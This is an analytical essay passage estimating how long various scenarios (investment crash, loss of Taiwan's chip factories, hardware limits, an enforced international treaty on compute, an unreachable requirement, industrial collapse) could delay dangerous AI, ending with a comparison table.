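Nuclear power is the best evidence that opposition can stop a profitable technology. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance from 1964, when a utility cancelled its planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. AI Impacts estimates that such countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by forgoing nuclear power. It attributes their choice to local protests that grew into national movements, political decisions, and accidents that frightened people without destroying the industry.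 American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. But China and South Korea kept building, and the countries that stopped could get electricity in other ways. An AI accident might produce a similar movement in some countries. That movement would delay dangerous AI much less than the opposition to nuclear power delayed reactors, because developers elsewhere could take the lead.

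Germline editing means making changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The tools are cheap and the method is public, so the restraint on germline editing holds without any control over equipment. It is the closest of the four cases to a ban on AI research. However, parents gain little from editing that they can't get by screening embryos, and a doctor who tries it risks losing their career and going to prison. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique, so the restraint may not last another decade.

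AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is a more systematic search for cases in which someone could have captured substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on the first three case studies, which cover nuclear power, geoengineering (the deliberate cooling of the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

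Even if something would be worth trillions of dollars, people won't necessarily do it, as these two cases show. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and says opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments. It puts the value of challenge trials for COVID-19 at a similar sum, plus 100,000 to a million lives. There it blames the incentives of the review boards that approve medical research, which are held responsible if a volunteer is harmed but get no credit if a faster vaccine saves lives.

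But most of that value would have gone to the public rather than to the people who had to decide. An AI developer keeps much of what its models earn, and a state keeps the military advantage. These cases also don't show how likely people are to hold back, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted and has no matching list of those they didn't. It lists the AI winters as another possible case, but hasn't investigated them.

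### An investment crash

A crash would weaken the profit motive and slow progress in chips and algorithms, which depends on spending. It would not erase published knowledge and might even speed up the spread of AI, because owners would rent out idle chips cheaply and researchers would look for new jobs.

In the earlier budget calculation, a developer that permanently lost three-quarters of its research money regained its old level of research input in five to eleven years, because chips kept getting cheaper. A crash followed by a normal recovery would therefore probably delay dangerous AI by three to ten years. If spending recovered but never grew again, the delay would be longer. In the example where dangerous AI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, there is an even chance of dangerous AI after 13 to 27 years of flat spending, compared with five years without a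 stall, which is a delay of 8 to 22 years.

After a crash, progress would resume once an AI product earned enough to fund more research. It could also continue through the slump at a company with loyal customers or in a country whose government kept funding it. A crash would stop progress for decades, as happened to supersonic passenger flight after Concorde, only if people were no longer willing to pay enough for better AI to cover its cost, and a fall in share prices wouldn't show that.

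### The loss of the leading chip factories

A war over Taiwan could destroy or cut off the factories where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Data centres elsewhere would keep running. In the earlier model of the chip stock, total computing power falls slowly at first without new chips, and the last chips wear out by the end of the fifth year. Owners who couldn't replace their chips would surely run them for longer.

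Epoch AI estimates a wait of four to five years for a new cutting-edge factory, so new supply could begin to arrive about when the old stock wears out. Production wouldn't stop completely in the meantime. TSMC already makes some AI chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel run advanced factories outside Taiwan. The main manufacturers of chipmaking machines are in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

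The only estimate for anything like this case is the rough calculation mentioned earlier, from a comment on the analysis of the tenfold cut in compute. In that calculation, strikes that removed 90 percent of the leading lab's compute and also hit the chip supply chain would delay ASI by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China.

A war over Taiwan might not damage existing data centres, so the same model would probably give a shorter delay for the loss of the factories alone. But a long war could keep engineers and machines from reaching new sites. An estimate of three to ten years seems reasonable. MIRI researchers have considered a more extreme case in which governments dismantle both the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. They think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

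War would also give each side more reason to build AI, for use in weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. The United States set aside $39 billion for domestic chip factories in 2022, when the main worry was a shortage. It would probably spend far more if it lost Taiwan's output.

### Chips and algorithms run out together

Chip designers could reach the physical limits of conventional hardware between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s. Algorithms have no known limit, but they improve slowly when researchers can't run more or larger experiments. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, only higher spending could raise effective compute.

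Such a stall could last a very long time, but it would start late. In the ten-OOM example with flat spending, chips that improve 20 percent a year would take 22 years to make computing 55 times cheaper, a limit within the range estimated earlier. In the middle case of the idea-production law, algorithms become about 330 times more efficient over the same period. Together these gains cover almost 4.3 of the ten OOMs, so there is a 43 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives before chips stop improving.

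After that, progress nearly stops. In the following twenty years, algorithms alone add less than 0.7 of an order of magnitude, which raises the chance that dangerous AI has arrived from 43 to 49 percent. If it hasn't arrived by the time chips reach their limit, it has only about a 12 percent chance of arriving in the next two decades.

The delay would be more useful if both kinds of progress ran out now. Developers could still increase their spending, up to a point. The four big cloud companies plan to invest about $725 billion this year, and ten times that would be roughly 6 percent of the world's output. In the example, that extra OOM would carry a 10 percent chance of dangerous AI. Any further increase would have to wait for economic growth.

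Nobody has good evidence that progress in chips and progress in algorithms are both about to run out, and the two have different causes. They could slow down together if spending stalled, because sales pay for chip research and algorithmic research needs computing power. Progress could restart with a different kind of hardware, such as analog or optical chips, or with AI that does research well enough to overcome the shortage of experiments. An idea like the one Byrnes expects would also restart it, since a brain-like system might need only ten existing chips.

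### An enforced international halt

Only a treaty could bring about a long stall on purpose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an early draft, which includes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's proposals are far more detailed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a moratorium on both developing and using frontier systems, to begin once governments have built the Off Switch and have the political will.

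*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would start well below today's frontier, since training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and there would be exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

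To check compliance, governments would have to find the chips. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track every new chip from the factory. At the monitored sites, inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips to confirm that owners were running old models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

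The draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues dislike this, but think an agreement would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

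The research ban matters because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. At peak speed, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored can do 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 10^24 limit would have to fall about 59,000-fold in ten years to hold capabilities where they are. One H100 could then do a forbidden run in five hours. If the research ban kept algorithmic gains to 10 percent a year, the limit would have to fall only 2.6-fold, and the 16 chips would need nine months for a forbidden run. That would still be a gap in the treaty, but inspectors would have some chance of closing it.

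Algorithms don't always improve steadily, either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which would probably need far less compute and could stay below every limit in the draft.

Secret research wouldn't need many chips. Barnett, who helped write the draft, estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied, and the draft lets anyone keep twice that many. But if Gundlach is right about scale, the most valuable ideas help mainly in large training runs, which inspectors are best at finding. The chip limits and the research ban therefore reinforce each other. A secret discovery would be much less useful to a group that couldn't scale it up, unless it was of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

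The delay would last as long as the agreement did, which would depend heavily on who joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years. Members would start with export controls and sanctions against states outside the agreement, and could go as far as disrupting a dangerous project.

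If a global agreement had a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about even odds of lasting 14 years. At 2 percent a year, it would have about even odds of lasting 34. Past treaties justify some caution, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. But that convention had no inspectors, and inspection is the core of MIRI's draft.

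Bostrom doubts that humanity could give up a technology for good. Enough people would have to want to give it up, every country would have to do so without leaving an underground movement, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. He adds that the surveillance needed might itself transform human life. A thirty-year stall would not have to be permanent, but it would still have to meet the other conditions. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of one to ten people.

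The draft lets chips and chip factories keep operating, so governments could accept it more easily but also break it more easily. A country that left could quickly switch its data centres to training, and it would have more computing power the longer the halt had lasted. If the chips and factories were dismantled, a country would need a decade or more to break out, but governments would have to give up much more.

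A halt also has to come early enough. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or do most AI research, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. In their latest update, from late 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so the political will would have to appear very quickly. They propose building up to a full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, which governments might accept before the rest.

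### A requirement beyond reach

Dangerous AI might need something that no developer can get this century. In that case, the supports would all remain but would not be enough, even as researchers kept their knowledge, chips and algorithms improved, and companies still wanted to succeed.

A stall could last decades if AI requires far more compute than developers can soon reach. By the estimate used earlier, a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose that building a mind also requires part of evolution's search, equivalent to a trillion lifetimes, or 3 × 10^35 FLOP at today's efficiency. The largest known training runs are about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving a gap of almost nine OOMs. With flat spending and chips that improve 20 percent a year, the earlier formulas give a wait of about fifty years. Chips would probably reach their limits well before then, making the wait much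 longer. The trillion is arbitrary, though. If a million lifetimes were enough, the gap would be less than three OOMs, which would take about 13 years to close by the same formulas.

AI could also stall because further progress needs an idea that no one has had yet. Lindy's rule gave a 25 percent chance that the next advance as large as deep learning would take more than 48 years. But one person could have the idea at any time, possibly without much warning, and end the stall.

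Bostrom describes a third version, in which the system is so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody can build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. A problem that only has many steps would not create a lasting barrier, because people will solve it given enough time. He finds the existing arguments that AI faces the more lasting kind of barrier weak. AI looks like an especially poor candidate for one, because developers build models by trial and error and the models work despite plenty of mistakes in their data and code. The existence of the human brain is also strong evidence against a requirement that nobody can ever meet.

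The main weakness of this scenario is that nobody could recognise it in advance. In 2045, after twenty years without dangerous AI, progress might remain blocked until 2200 or resume after a discovery two years later. Policymakers could not safely relax, because they would not know which to expect.

### A general collapse of industry

A nuclear war or a terrible pandemic is the only scenario that damages all five supports. It could destroy so much industry that nobody could make advanced chips. Chip factories would be among the hardest things to restore because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries. Money, research teams and data centres would disappear at the same time. Some knowledge would be lost too, because much of what engineers know about running a chip factory isn't written down.

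Bostrom argues that even this would probably be temporary. Past collapses were local, and other advanced societies carried on. A worldwide collapse would leave no such societies, but he finds it hard to imagine a disaster that humans could survive but never rebuild from. The survivors would have libraries and the remaining machines to learn from.

If the collapse destroyed 90 percent of the world's output and the economy then doubled about every twenty years, which Bostrom gives as its normal pace, recovery would take roughly 66 years. Countries have sometimes rebuilt much faster. West German industry passed its prewar output by the early 1950s, with American help and a workforce that had kept its skills. If the world economy doubled every ten years, it would recover in about 33. Advanced chip production would probably recover later than most industries, since people would rebuild farms,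 power and medicine first.

This stall would itself be a global catastrophe, so it can't count as a way to avoid one. It would also change how the survivors approached AI, though it is hard to guess how. They might be more careful with dangerous technology, or they might be so poor and divided that they would accept any advantage it offered.

### The six scenarios compared

The delays in the table are rough judgements based on the calculations above. They apply only if the stall begins before dangerous AI is close, because a later stall would delay it much less.

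| Scenario | Supports disabled | Likely delay | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment crash | Profit motive, for a time; chips and algorithms slow down | 3–10 years, or up to about 20 if spending stays flat | One solvent company or government carries on |
| Loss of leading chip factories | Supply of new chips | 3–10 years | Other countries build factories, with a stronger military motive |
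| Chips and algorithms run out together | Chips and algorithms | Decades, once both have run out | The limits may come after dangerous AI does, and a new idea could bypass them |
| Enforced international halt | Algorithms, training on large clusters, spread; motives in part | As long as governments enforce it, possibly decades | A state leaves, or a secret group finds a method that needs few chips |
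| Requirement beyond reach | None, but together they aren't enough | Decades to centuries | Nobody can tell in advance that the barrier is there |
| General collapse of industry | All five, though only some of the knowledge | Roughly 30–70 years | Survivors rebuild, and the collapse is itself a catastrophe |
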